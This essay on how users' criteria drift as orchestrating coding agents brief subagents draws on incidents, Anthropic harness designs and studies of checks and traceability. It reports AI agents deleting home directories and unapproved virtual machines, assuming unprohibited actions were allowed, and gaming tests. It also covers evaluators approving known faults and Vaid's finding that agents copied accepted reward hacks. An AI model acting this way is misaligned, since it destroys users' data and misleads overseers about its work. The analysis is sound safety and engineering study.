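The most publicised failure of a coding subagent happened on July 10, 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the investor Matt Shumer was using Codex for a cleanup task in Ultra, a mode with high autonomy. The model was GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). A subagent assigned to review work reportedly got a folder's location wrong and ran a permanent delete command on Shumer's home directory, where a Mac keeps a user's personal files. Most of the files were gone by the time he stopped the process.

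Neither Shumer's account nor OpenAI's explanation establishes what the subagent's brief said. It may have asked only for a review, in which case deleting anything went beyond the brief. Or it may have asked the subagent to remove temporary files, in which case the subagent was doing the task it was given, but in the wrong place.

OpenAI's explanation suggests that the deletions had a cause other than the brief. Willison (2026) quotes a July 16 statement by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, based on "a handful of reports" of deleted files. Most often, Sottiaux wrote, Codex was running with full access to the computer and without sandboxing, which confines a program to certain folders. The model then tried to change HOME, the setting that holds the location of the home directory, to a temporary folder. It later deleted the real home directory, mistaking it for the temporary folder.

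If that is what happened to Shumer, no criterion had to change when the task was passed to the subagent. The brief could have said "delete nothing outside the temporary folder", and the subagent could have interpreted this correctly, tried to comply and still made the same mistake. The case is therefore poor evidence of criterion drift, but it strongly supports limiting what subagents can do as well as giving them good instructions.

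Another incident from the same week looks more like a handoff problem. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, reports that the developer Joey Kudish saw the model finish his task correctly and then start a cleanup he hadn't requested. By his account, a subagent received an incorrect or incomplete path and began deleting files from his home directory. He recovered them from backups. The brief seems to have contained a wrong detail, as in the searches where an orchestrator described a book as a film, but the model's earlier decision to start the cleanup was the larger error.

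According to Ticong's summary of OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.6 could be too persistent in testing and could assume that it was allowed to do anything not explicitly prohibited. If an orchestrator leaves "ask before changing the schema" out of a brief, a subagent with that tendency could take the omission as permission, even if the orchestrator expected it to be careful anyway. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* adds that, according to OpenAI, system prompts urging the model to be especially persistent make its destructive behaviour worse. Briefs that say "don't stop until it works" might have a similar effect, although OpenAI's warning was about system prompts.

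In August, Codex began checking the target of every deletion command before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a consultancy's digest of press coverage. OpenAI also closed a route by which full-access mode could switch on unintentionally. Checking commands before they run can stop a disastrous one whatever the brief said, but only if OpenAI can recognise the danger without knowing the user. Such a check couldn't enforce a condition like the one about schema changes.

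### Three causes of the same failure

Suppose the CSV export comes back with a new library installed. The user is annoyed and assumes that the subagent ignored the rule. The finished code would look the same in each of these cases:

| Cause | The user's request | The brief | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in the brief | "Add no new dependencies" | nothing about libraries | pass on the rule |
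| Received and ignored | "Add no new dependencies" | "Add no new dependencies" | block or check installations |
| Never stated | nothing about libraries | nothing about libraries | ask the user |

To tell the possible causes apart, someone needs the user's request, the brief and everything else the subagent could read, such as a CLAUDE.md file. Neither test results nor the label "disobeyed the task specification" is enough to identify the cause.

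One of the incidents in OpenAI's testing clearly belongs in the second row. As Ticong describes it, a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a shared server). The agent couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking and deleted their workspaces, possibly along with unsaved work. A more faithful brief would not have prevented this, because the agent already had the names.

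When the brief weakens a criterion, it is harder to tell whether the brief or the subagent is at fault. A subagent told to "prefer the libraries already in the project" arguably followed that instruction even if it installed a new one. A practical test is to run the same subagent several times with the weakened brief and several times with the user's own words. If it installs new libraries only with the weakened brief, the brief was at fault. If it installs them with both, the subagent was. Repeated runs are needed because the same model can behave differently from one run to the next. Sun and colleagues made much the same comparison when they repaired handoffs.

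A subagent can't distinguish a lost criterion from one that was never stated, because both are missing from its instructions. Chacón Sartori's barest specification could reflect a careless orchestrator or a user who hadn't thought about data structures. The orchestrator may still have a lost criterion in its context window, but only the user can settle one that was never stated. Yan's list of skills that agents lacked includes recognising when a decision exceeds their authority and telling a person.

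Delegation also creates criteria that no user would think to state. In Garg's session, one of four subagents ran a command that temporarily sets aside every unsaved change in the repository while the others were still editing files there. Nothing broke, but the command could have removed their work mid-edit. The command is reasonable for an agent working alone. The danger came from the orchestrator's decision to run several agents at once, so Garg's request contained no rule against the command, and the orchestrator needed to write one.

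## Who checks the work, and against which version of the criteria?

The orchestrator, a separate reviewing agent, a test suite or some mixture of these usually checks a subagent's work before a user sees it. The check can catch a criterion that was dropped before it reached the subagent, but only if the checker's version of the criteria still includes it.

Suppose in the export example the subagent deletes a failing test, installs a library, adds a column to a table and delivers an export that takes 20 seconds for 100,000 rows. The orchestrator sends the result to a reviewing agent along with the brief. The remaining tests pass. The weakened brief allows the new library and column, and 20 seconds may seem quick enough when the export only has to "stay fast on large reports". The reviewer correctly approves the work because it meets the brief, even though the user would reject it on four counts.

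A stricter reviewer wouldn't help much here, because the mistake is in the text it compares the work with. Other points of comparison would give different results:

| The checker compares the work with | Likely verdict |
|---|---|
| The brief | Passes everything |
| The test suite, as the subagent left it | Passes everything, since the failing test is gone and no other test covers the new limits |
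| A contract that the subagent and the checker agreed from the brief | Fails the slow export if they settled on a strict enough time limit, and passes the rest |
| The original request | Fails the slow export, the deleted test and the new library, and queries the column |

Only a check against the original request leads to the right verdict, but the checker also needs the original test files and dependency list, and a record of the conversation to tell whether the user approved the column. Even then, a check at the end finds the column only after the subagent has added it. Sun and colleagues' experiments also showed that the outcome can be good even when the handoff was damaged, so a pass doesn't prove that the brief was sound.

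The request also has a weakness, because users rarely explain how to check what they ask for. Developers have therefore tried to turn requests into something more precise before the work starts. Two published designs from Anthropic show the benefits of doing this and the problems that remain.

### A list that agents could mark but not rewrite

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) deals with jobs too long for one context window, such as building a copy of the claude.ai website. Claude tended to attempt the whole job at once and run out of context halfway through a feature. Later in the project, a new session would see that much of it worked and declare the job finished.

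To prevent this, the first session expanded the user's prompt into a file of more than 200 features. Each entry described a feature, listed the steps for testing it and had a "passes" field, initially set to false. The steps for the New Chat button, for example, included clicking it and checking that the new conversation appeared in the sidebar. Each later session chose one unfinished feature, built it, tested it and changed its "passes" field to true.

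The later sessions had instructions to edit only that field in the file. Anthropic also recommends in its documentation reminding the model that "it is unacceptable to remove or edit tests". The team stored the list as JSON, a rigid data format, because the model was less likely to overwrite a JSON file than an ordinary text document. These measures discourage rewriting but don't prevent it, because an agent that could change one field could change the others. Anthropic gives no figures for how often that happened. To prevent such edits, a developer could keep the list where agents can't write to it and give them a tool that changes only the "passes" field.

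Even when the list was intact, Claude would run unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, or send a few requests to the server, and then mark a feature as complete when it didn't work for someone using the site. Giving Claude control of a browser helped a great deal, but it couldn't see the browser's own pop-up alerts, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

The list is also a restatement, written by an agent that expanded a short prompt into hundreds of entries. Preventing later sessions from changing it also preserves the first session's mistakes. This seems to have been a real problem, since such lists could force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions, according to AI Engineer's *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026), a write-up of a talk by two Anthropic staff.

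The format suits some criteria better than others. "All dates in the file must be in UTC" would make a good entry, with steps for exporting a report and reading the dates. "Ask me before you change the database schema" isn't a feature, and no sequence of clicks would test it, so an agent told to list features could easily leave it out.

### Agreeing what "done" means before coding

In March 2026, Anthropic described a more elaborate harness with three agents. A planner expanded a prompt of one to four sentences into a product specification. A generator wrote the code, one feature at a time. An evaluator then operated the running application through a browser, as a user would, and graded it. Anthropic told the planner to keep the specification general, because a wrong technical detail there could spread through everything built on it.

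A general specification is hard to test, so the generator and evaluator negotiated a contract before each stage of the work. The generator proposed what to build and how to verify it. The evaluator could object that the plan was too broad, or that a test was too weak or missed an unusual case. They exchanged files until they agreed, and then the generator started coding. The contract for one stage, the level editor of a program for making retro video games, had 27 criteria. If the work fell below the threshold on any of the evaluator's grades, the stage failed and the work went back to the generator with detailed feedback.

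The engineer who built the harness compared it with a single agent given the same prompt. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its games didn't respond to the keyboard. The harness's program had games that a person could play, but it cost more than 20 times as much to produce. The evaluator caught faults that included a mistake in how the server matched web addresses, which the unit tests had missed.

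The evaluator needed a lot of correction to reach that standard. In early runs it found real faults, then managed to "talk itself into deciding they weren't a big deal" and approved the work. The engineer repeatedly read its logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with and revised its instructions. It still overlooked bugs in parts of the program that it hadn't explored thoroughly. A checker can therefore receive a criterion intact, find that the work fails it, and approve the work anyway. Sending the evaluator the user's exact words might fix a bad brief, but it wouldn't make the evaluator less lenient.

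According to AI Engineer, the evaluator had two versions of the criteria, the contract and the planner's specification, which the harness regularly inserted into the generator's and evaluator's sessions. This kept the work close to the specification over several hours. In a later test, where the task was to build a music production program, the evaluator noticed that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and failed the work because the specification "explicitly calls for" such features.

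But the planner wrote the specification, which went well beyond the prompt. The user had asked for a game maker with a level editor, a sprite editor, behaviours for the objects in a game and a way to test it. The specification had 16 features, including sound effects, an AI level designer and games that people could share by link. The engineer had told the planner to be ambitious and to add AI features, so he got roughly what he wanted. Another user might have wanted only the four features, and the evaluator would still have failed a game maker that lacked the rest. Similarly, if a planner left the schema rule out of its specification, inserting that specification into every session would repeat the omission.

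The engineer removed parts of the design as the models improved. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer rushed to finish as its context window filled up, so he stopped restarting it with a fresh context. With Opus 4.6 he also dropped the division into stages, and the evaluator graded the whole program once after the build instead of grading after each feature. He found that the evaluator was unnecessary for work the model could do reliably alone, but it still caught gaps in harder work, such as a record button in the music program that switched on and off without recording anything. He kept the planner because the generator built a less complete program without it.

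This account is good evidence that a separate evaluator can find faults that the generator misses, but it provides little evidence about criterion drift. It comes from one team, which judged the finished programs largely by using them and did not count how many of the user's criteria reached the specification or the contracts. The prompts quoted also contained no side constraints that could go missing, such as "add no new dependencies". For example, "Build a fully featured DAW in the browser" (a DAW is a music production program) only sets a goal and names a technology. Both models are now several versions old, so the point at which an evaluator becomes unnecessary has probably moved again.

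### What a test leaves out

Tests avoid some of an evaluator's leniency, because a program that compares two numbers reports any difference, while an evaluator may find a reason to ignore it. To become a test, a criterion needs something a program can observe, a definite expected result and an example to try. Each of the six criteria in the export request can be checked automatically, but only in part.

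| Criterion | A possible check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 rows in under 5 seconds | Time the export of one report with 100,000 rows | Reports with more columns take longer |
| Administrators only | Request the file from an administrator's account and an ordinary one | A copied download link works for anyone |
| Dates in UTC | Compare one exported file with the expected dates | A date column missing from the sample is in local time |
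| Existing tests pass unmodified | Restore the original test files and run them | A changed setting makes the test runner skip some |
| No new dependencies | Compare the dependency lists before and after | The subagent copied a library's code into the project |
| Ask before changing the schema | Require a recorded approval for every schema change | The user approved a different change |

The first three checks need only the finished export. The next two need the state of the project before the work began. The schema check needs a trustworthy record of what the user approved. The approval must come from the user, since an agent can write something that looks like an approval.

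Rules about how to work, like this one, are easy to neglect in a system built around tests. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University research group, argues that coding agents should extract such rules from a request and enforce them. Its examples are required steps, coding conventions and the duty to ask for clarification.

An agent can also try to pass the test instead of meeting the criterion behind it. A user who had tried Cursor's Composer 2.5 model on several projects complained of this in a forum post, *Coding behavioral anti-patterns observed from composer2.5 implementation work*. When an outcome was hard to prove, the agent optimised something visible and easier instead. The tests passed and the agent's report was confident, but an independent review found that the software didn't do what its users needed. The post doesn't count how often this happened, so it shows only that one experienced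 user recognised the pattern.

Some criteria are hard to test. Before the game maker, Anthropic's engineer had used a generator and an evaluator to design web pages. An agent can't consistently answer "Is this design beautiful?", so he replaced the question with four criteria (design quality, originality, craft and functionality) and gave the evaluator examples of how he would score them. The designs improved, but the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" in the criteria also made them look more alike. The agents had treated the substitute criteria as the goal, including a phrase he hadn't meant as a requirement.

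The music program's evaluator could set the tempo, write a melody and confirm that every control worked, but it couldn't hear the result. People who listened to it thought the music was poor. A checker in that position should report that it couldn't check the sound, because a pass based only on the controls would suggest that someone had checked the sound too.

### Checking decisions with a program

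*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more precise handoffs and automatic checks would stop agents from breaking a user's requirements. Its 48 main tasks used invented office scenarios, such as approving payments, and each required agents to choose whole-number values for three settings. The user's request contained two mandatory requirements and some preferences, mixed in with background sentences and a withdrawn draft that looked like a rule. Only the orchestrator read the request. Two subagents proposed values based on the orchestrator's handoff, and a third agent, the merger, combined their proposals into a decision.

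The researchers compared three main forms of handoff:

- A free-text summary stated the requirements and preferences in ordinary sentences.
- A JSON handoff listed each requirement in its own entry, still in words.
- A manifest paired an exact quotation from the request with a predicate, a condition that a program can evaluate. For instance, "the two budgets together must not exceed 10" would become *a* + *b* ≤ 10.

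For the manifest, a program first discarded any entry whose quotation didn't appear word for word in the request. It later tested the merger's decision against every predicate. If the decision failed, the merger got one chance to repair it, and after a second failure the system made no decision. The researchers also tried a JSON handoff with a language model as the checker, under the same rule. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, in runs with no attack on the system:

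| Handoff and checker | Met every requirement | Broke a requirement | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, no checker | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| JSON, no checker | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| JSON, model as checker | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| Manifest, program as checker | 43.8% | 14.6% | 41.7% |
| Error-free manifest, program as checker | 60.4% | 0% | 39.6% |

Putting the requirements in a list did little by itself. Adding a checker cut the violations sharply, but mainly because the system refused to decide. The agents produced no more correct decisions with a manifest than with plain JSON. This could still be a good trade for payments, where a person can handle a refusal more easily than a wrong transfer, but it would be a poor one for an agent meant to work overnight without supervision.

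The program and the model performed similarly as checkers in this table, with violations in 7 and 9 of the 48 tasks. The program's advantage was clearer in a direct comparison, in which Chen and colleagues gave both checkers the same manifest and 61 decisions that broke a requirement. The program caught 78.7% of them and the model 59.0%. These decisions came from runs in which the researchers had fed false information to one of the agents, but not to the checkers. On 28 acceptable decisions from runs without an attack, the model's false alarm rate was 43 percentage points higher than the program's. The checking model was the same small Qwen, so a stronger one might well close the gap.

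The program can evaluate a predicate perfectly, but it missed a fifth of the bad decisions because some of the predicates were wrong. In the runs without an attack, the orchestrator's manifests included about 85% of the real requirements, and only 70% of the manifests' entries matched a real requirement. When the researchers supplied a correct manifest, no violations remained. The errors had all arisen when the first agent turned the request into a list.

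Most of the wrong entries were preferences that the orchestrator had recorded as mandatory. In the export example, this would be like changing "I'd like the file to be small" to "the file must be under 1 MB". The quotation test didn't catch these entries because the user had written the quoted words. The test confirms where an entry came from, but not whether its predicate has the same meaning and binding force as the quote.

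Stronger checks slightly worsened results for two other models that already handled the JSON version well. Gpt-oss-20b broke a requirement in 1 of 36 tasks with unchecked JSON and in 4 with a manifest, while Gemma-4-12B went from 3 to 6. The program enforced conditions that the orchestrator had extracted incorrectly. Gpt-oss-20b also failed to produce a usable manifest in 8 of the 36 tasks. The differences in violations are too small to prove much, but they show that a strict check of the wrong criteria can be worse than no check. The researchers tested no flagship models.

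They also tried checking the manifest itself against the original request. A program looked for words such as "must" and "never" in sentences that no valid entry covered, and for entries marked as mandatory whose quotations contained no such word. If it found a problem, the system stopped before any subagent began work. When the researchers applied this check to the recorded runs, violations in those without an attack fell from 7 to 0 for Qwen, 4 to 1 for gpt-oss and 6 to 0 for Gemma.

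For Qwen, the extra check stopped 22 of the 48 runs. Seven of these would have ended in a violation, 11 would have produced no decision anyway, and 4 would have been correct. That is an acceptable loss for removing every violation, but the conditions were close to ideal. One generator had written all the requests using the same sentence patterns, and the researchers knew those patterns when they chose the words to look for. A user who wrote "please leave the tables alone" would have stated a requirement without using any obvious marker.

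The experiments don't establish how much of this applies to coding, because many real requirements can't be written as predicates, as the researchers note. In deliberate attacks, a digital signature protected the manifest from later changes, but not from false text that influenced the orchestrator before signing.

### When a bad result passes the check

A verdict can also affect agents other than the one under review. If agents can see each other's accepted work, they may take it as a guide to what the system really requires. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this with programming problems in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so a correct program would fail it. Every agent had instructions not to tamper with tests or write code to suit particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task as specified.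 Breaking those rules to pass the faulty test counted as cheating.

In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The agents lowered the standard they worked to even though their instructions prohibited cheating throughout, and their written reasoning often cited the earlier acceptance as a justification.

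One sentence about acceptance may have a similar effect. Lone agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told that a submission counted as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Agents without that sentence cheated in 4 of 68, but they had also been told they were in a team, so the comparison isn't perfect. The export brief has a similar sentence, "Make sure the test suite passes". An orchestrator probably means this as one condition among several, but a subagent could read it as the definition of success.

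Catching a cheat didn't always stop later agents from cheating. A reviewing agent approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the shared record, almost always marked as rejected. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat there, 59 cheated themselves, having learned a method that passed the test. Vaid suggests removing rejected cheats from the record but hasn't tested this.

The results also depended on the model. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The researcher planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a faulty test, so the rates don't measure how common this behavior is in ordinary work.

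A fresh context largely removed the effect. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. A subagent that starts with only a brief can miss the user's limits, but it may also avoid the orchestrator's bad habits.

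## What does requirements traceability do about the same problem?

Software engineers had a version of this problem long before agents did. A customer's requirement passes through a specification, a design, code and tests, often written by different people, and any of them can drop or alter it. Requirements traceability is the practice of recording links between these stages so that anyone can find out what happened to each requirement. *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994) defines it as the ability to "describe and follow the life of a requirement", forwards from its origin and backwards from the finished product.

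DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, and ISO 26262-6, the standard for software in cars, explicitly require traceability, according to *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016). Manufacturers need traceability links to argue that a product is safe, because they must show where each safety requirement came from and how the software meets it.

### How tracing works

The team gives each requirement a stable identifier, such as R1, which stays the same even if the wording changes. It then links R1 to its source and to the design, code and tests that are meant to satisfy it. These links make three checks possible:

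- Coverage analysis follows the links forwards and looks for requirements that lead nowhere, such as one that has no test.
- Tracing backwards starts from a piece of code and looks for the requirement that justifies it.
- Impact analysis starts from a changed requirement and finds everything that may have to change with it. Many tools flag those links for review until someone confirms that both ends still agree.

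Requirements traceability doesn't work without links between artifacts such as requirements and tests. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) describes researchers who set out to help a large telecommunications company with its software quality but couldn't do the analysis they had planned because the links between requirements and tests were missing.

### A trace table for the export

This is how a trace table might look for the CSV export after the subagent has finished. It starts from the user's request.

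| ID | User's criterion | In the brief | In the code | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 100,000 rows in under 5 seconds | "stay fast on large reports" | export query, file writer | none |
| R2 | Administrators only | "restrict it to administrators" | permission check | request the file as an ordinary user |
| R3 | Dates in UTC | "write all dates in UTC" | date formatter | compare the dates in a sample file |
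| R4 | Existing tests pass unmodified | "make sure the test suite passes" | not applicable | run the test suite |
| R5 | No new dependencies | "prefer the libraries already in the project" | not applicable | none |
| R6 | Ask before changing the schema | nothing | not applicable | none |

The schema rule has an identifier, but the brief leaves it out. The schema rule, R1 and R5 all lack checks. Tracing backwards from the code also reveals a new database column and a new library that don't serve any criterion on the list. An orchestrator could spot all of this without understanding much about databases.

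The weakened criteria are harder to catch. R5 has an entry in the brief, so a program that only looks for empty cells would mark it as covered. R4 also has a check, but running the suite doesn't show that the subagent deleted a test. A link records only that two pieces of text are related, so someone still has to compare them to see whether the second is as binding as the first.

Which omissions the table shows also depends on where its first column comes from. If the orchestrator had built that column from the brief, R6 would have no row, and the table would not show the most serious omission.

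Gotel and Finkelstein found the same weakness in ordinary software projects when they surveyed and interviewed practitioners, observed some at work, and reviewed over 100 tools. They distinguished tracing that begins at the written specification from tracing how people's original statements became that specification. Most tools supported the first kind, but most problems that practitioners blamed on poor traceability came from a lack of the second. A subagent's specification is its brief, so criterion drift happens before the specification is complete, the stage that the tools covered least.

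### Derived requirements

Some criteria have to change when an orchestrator delegates part of a task. A subagent that works only on the database query can't be responsible for the speed of the whole export, so the orchestrator needs to turn the export's 5-second limit into a criterion for the query. The legitimate way to do this is to write a derived requirement, which is a new requirement meant to satisfy a higher one, and to include a link to the higher requirement and the reason for the new one.

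Suppose the orchestrator gives the query to one subagent and the writing of the file to another:

| ID | Requirement | Derived from | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Export 100,000 rows in under 5 seconds | the user's request | |
| R1.1 | Fetch 100,000 rows in under 3 seconds | R1 | the query is the slower step |
| R1.2 | Write 100,000 rows to the file in under 2 seconds | R1 | 3 + 2 = 5 |

If both subagents succeed, the export takes under 5 seconds, provided that nothing else takes noticeable time. The recorded reason lets a reviewer question that assumption. For example, the permission check also takes time, so it might be safer to allow only 1.5 seconds for writing the file. R1 keeps its own test because only a timed run of the whole export shows whether it finishes in under 5 seconds.

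"It needs to stay fast on large reports" also restates R1, but nobody can tell from it whether a subagent that obeys it will satisfy the user. It has no number to add up and no link to the 5-second limit. R1.1 differs from the user's words at least as much, but it isn't drift, because the original limit still applies and anyone can check the step from that limit to R1.1.

The links also help settle who may change which requirement. If the query takes 3.5 seconds and the file takes 1, R1.1 fails even though the export is fast enough for the user. The orchestrator can change the split to 4 and 1 without asking the user. If no split works, it has to go back to the user, because only the user can change the 5-second limit.

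DO-178C uses "derived" in a somewhat different sense, for requirements that don't trace directly to a higher-level requirement or that go beyond it. Developers have to justify each derived requirement and report it to the people assessing the safety of the whole system. If an orchestrator made up an instruction to separate the columns with semicolons, that would count as a derived requirement. Orchestrators can't avoid making such choices, but if they record which choices were their own, a user can find and overrule them.

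### Does tracing help people?

The best-known experiment is by Mäder and Egyed (2015), in *Do Developers Benefit from Requirements Traceability*. They had 71 people redo real maintenance tasks from two software projects, half of the tasks with trace links and half without. The participants sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend less on programming skill. With links, they were 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

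That's a large benefit, but it comes from having links, and the experiment didn't count the work of creating them. It also tested whether links help people find the right code to change, not whether they help an orchestrator notice a criterion it has dropped.

In *Preventing Defects* (2017), Patrick Rempel and Patrick Mäder measured how completely the links in 24 open-source projects supported four development activities. For three of the four, more complete links were associated with a lower defect rate. This result bears more directly on whether tracing improves the finished work, but the links needn't be the cause, since a careful team may well both keep better links and write better code.

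### Cost and decay

The standing objection to traceability is that it takes too much work and its records soon go out of date. Gotel and Finkelstein reported that teams saw it as an optional extra and gave it too little time. The people who had to record the information often weren't the ones who needed it later, and even a well-organised record could be out of date.

Rempel describes an analysis of the trace information that manufacturers submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration when seeking approval for medical devices. The manufacturers had all tried to follow the agency's guidelines, but almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies, such as missing or redundant links. If companies keep poor records when a regulator will read them, a small team is unlikely to do better voluntarily.

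One reply is that agents can now do this work. A model can update a table after every change for the price of some tokens, regardless of who benefits. Two studies from 2026 test parts of this reply, one by keeping links while agents write the software and the other by reconstructing them afterwards.

### Keeping links while agents write code

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) begin *TraceDev* with a failure in ChatDev, the simulated software company. They gave ChatDev a use case (a structured description of how someone uses a system) for editing records in a tourism application. One entry condition was "The agency has logged in". ChatDev's code followed the main steps but left this condition out.

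This fits the usual pattern, since the goal was kept but a limit on who could pursue it was lost. The researchers blame the lack of traceability. But this is a single example, chosen to motivate their design, and it doesn't show whether the condition was lost between agents or the programming agent received it and ignored it.

TraceDev is their alternative, with five agents. A Refiner rewrites the use case in a standard format, a Designer draws up diagrams of the program, a Developer writes the code and a Tester writes and runs tests. The fifth agent, the Validator, maintains a graph of links in these steps:

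1. A program splits the refined use case into separate items, such as entry conditions, steps and quality requirements.
2. A language model looks for a part of the design that corresponds to each item.
3. A program that analyses the structure of the code looks for each part of the design there.
4. The Validator reports any item without a link, and the Designer or Developer tries to fix it, for up to three rounds.

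The researchers compared TraceDev with ChatDev and MetaGPT on 125 use cases from two real systems, eTour (tourism) and SMOS (education). A language model wrote the tests from the use cases and the systems' real code, and the researchers kept only tests that the real code passed. The generated programs passed these shares:

| System | eTour, Gemini 2.5 Flash | SMOS, Gemini 2.5 Flash | eTour, DeepSeek-V3.2 | SMOS, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
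|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceDev | 53.6% | 56.8% | 47.2% | 44.8% |
| ChatDev | 23.4% | 24.7% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
| MetaGPT | 18.7% | 12.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |

TraceDev did at least twice as well in every comparison, though it still failed about half of the tests. The links also add less overhead than the objection would suggest. With Gemini on eTour, TraceDev used 11% more tokens than ChatDev and took 385 seconds per use case, compared with ChatDev's 220. With DeepSeek, it used fewer tokens and less time than ChatDev.

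These comparisons don't show how much the links contributed, because TraceDev differs from the older systems in many ways. The researchers also removed one agent at a time, using DeepSeek on eTour. Removing the Validator caused the largest drop in the share of tested behaviour that a judging model could find in the code, from 54.8% to 39.9%, slightly below ChatDev's 41.6%. The share of tests passed fell most when they removed the Tester, from 47.2% to 13.9%.

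Removing the Validator removes both the links and the rounds of correction that depend on them. An agent that simply reread the use case and listed what was missing might have done as well, but the study didn't test one.

A more basic problem with using this design against criterion drift is that the graph starts from the Refiner's version of the use case, which is itself a restatement. A program checks that version's format, but not whether it keeps the original meaning. If the Refiner dropped the login condition, the graph would have no item for it and could still look complete.

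The researchers acknowledge that a wrong link may cause unnecessary changes, but it could also hide a real omission. If the model wrongly linked a "user" class in the design to the login condition, the Validator would have nothing to report. The graph also has no links to tests, so it can't show which requirements are untested.

### Reconstructing links afterwards

Most existing code has no trace links, nor does most code that agents write. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5 could recover them from finished code. The test used three Java projects whose true links people had already recorded: eTour, the health-records system iTrust, and Dronology, which controls drones. Together these have 987 links between 246 requirements and 526 files.

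The baseline first searches for the 20 files that most resemble a requirement, then asks the model about each one separately. In the new methods, the model sees the whole codebase. One method uses a single agent. Another adds a critic that looks for wrong links and an author that revises the list. In the third, one agent argues for links, another argues against them, and a judge decides. The researchers also tried both a cautious prompt and an inclusive one that told the model to prefer false links to missed ones. The averages over the three projects were:

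| Method | True links found | Proposed links that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Search first, cautious | 42.3% | 43.6% |
| Single agent, cautious | 50.4% | 43.5% |
| Single agent, inclusive | 80.9% | 17.8% |
| Critic and author, inclusive | 66.5% | 26.9% |
| Debate, cautious | 60.2% | 35.8% |
| Debate, inclusive | 71.0% | 24.5% |

Debate did best on a combined score that favours finding links, with 50.8% for the cautious prompt and 49.5% for the inclusive one, compared with 46.3% for the inclusive single agent. In practice, debate left fewer links for a person to review. On eTour, the inclusive single agent proposed 1,141 links, of which 269 were correct, while debate reduced the list to 797, of which 257 were correct. On Dronology, debate halved the list, but the share of true links found fell from about 70% to 50%.

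The hardest requirements to trace were those that apply throughout a program. One of Dronology's requirements is that every waypoint must have a longitude, latitude and altitude, and 76 of the project's 184 files help satisfy it. The cautious single agent found two of those files, both with documentation that closely matched the requirement, and the inclusive one found 28. "All dates in the file must be in UTC" is a similar criterion, because any code that handles a date could violate it.

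These error rates are too high for finding lost criteria automatically. If a requirement has no recovered link, nobody may have implemented it, or the model may have missed the link. With the inclusive prompts, more than 70% of the proposed links are wrong on average, so a lost criterion could easily get a false link and look covered. GPT-5 is an old model by now, and newer ones would probably do better. But no model could recover a link from the finished code to "Ask me before you change the database schema", because obeying that rule leaves nothing in the code.

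It therefore makes more sense to record the links during the work, when the orchestrator still has the request and the subagent can identify the instruction it is carrying out. These records wouldn't be fully reliable either. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents' descriptions of their code changes didn't always match the changes. TraceDev's evaluation measured the quality of its programs but not the accuracy of its links, so it is still unclear how well agents keep such records.

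### When the user changes a criterion

A trace table that preserved the first version of every criterion forever would also cause problems, because people often find out what they want by looking at results. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues observed this in nine practitioners who graded a language model's outputs while developing automatic checks for them. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. Some added a criterion after seeing a kind of mistake they hadn't expected, and some reinterpreted a criterion they already had.

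The paper calls this "criteria drift". The name is easy to confuse with criterion drift, but the meaning is nearly the opposite, because here the person entitled to set the criteria changes them. The user in the export example might open the first CSV file and decide that each date also needs a time zone label. An orchestrator that then held the user to the original request would be wrong.

Agents often handle such changes badly. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned 125 automatically graded tasks, such as coding and database questions, into conversations in which a simulated user later replaced some details and withdrew some constraints. They included a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would change the grade. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, got full marks on 58–64% of the tasks when they received the final version in one message,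 but on only 18–26% in the conversations with the most changes.

Conversation length explains little of this. In one comparison, the average score was 0.778 with a single message and 0.734 in a long conversation without revisions, but 0.469 in an equally long one with revisions. Ordinary compaction didn't reliably help, perhaps because a summary can contain both the old value and the new one without making clear which applies.

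The researchers then added a tracker that updates a list of the current requirements after every message and gives the agent this list before it answers. The list also omits conclusions that the agent had drawn from a withdrawn requirement. With Qwen3.5-122B, this raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. A perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549, still far below the 0.778 for a single message. But the researchers couldn't show that the tracker was better than a plain recap that used as many model calls and tokens. The benefit may come from repeating the current requirements just before the answer, in whatever form.

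### Version control for criteria

Programmers already use version control to record who changed which line of code, and when. Criteria need something similar. Suppose the user writes halfway through the export job that 10 seconds will do. A good record would then show:

| ID | Requirement | Status | Changed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, version 1 | Export 100,000 rows in under 5 seconds | replaced | |
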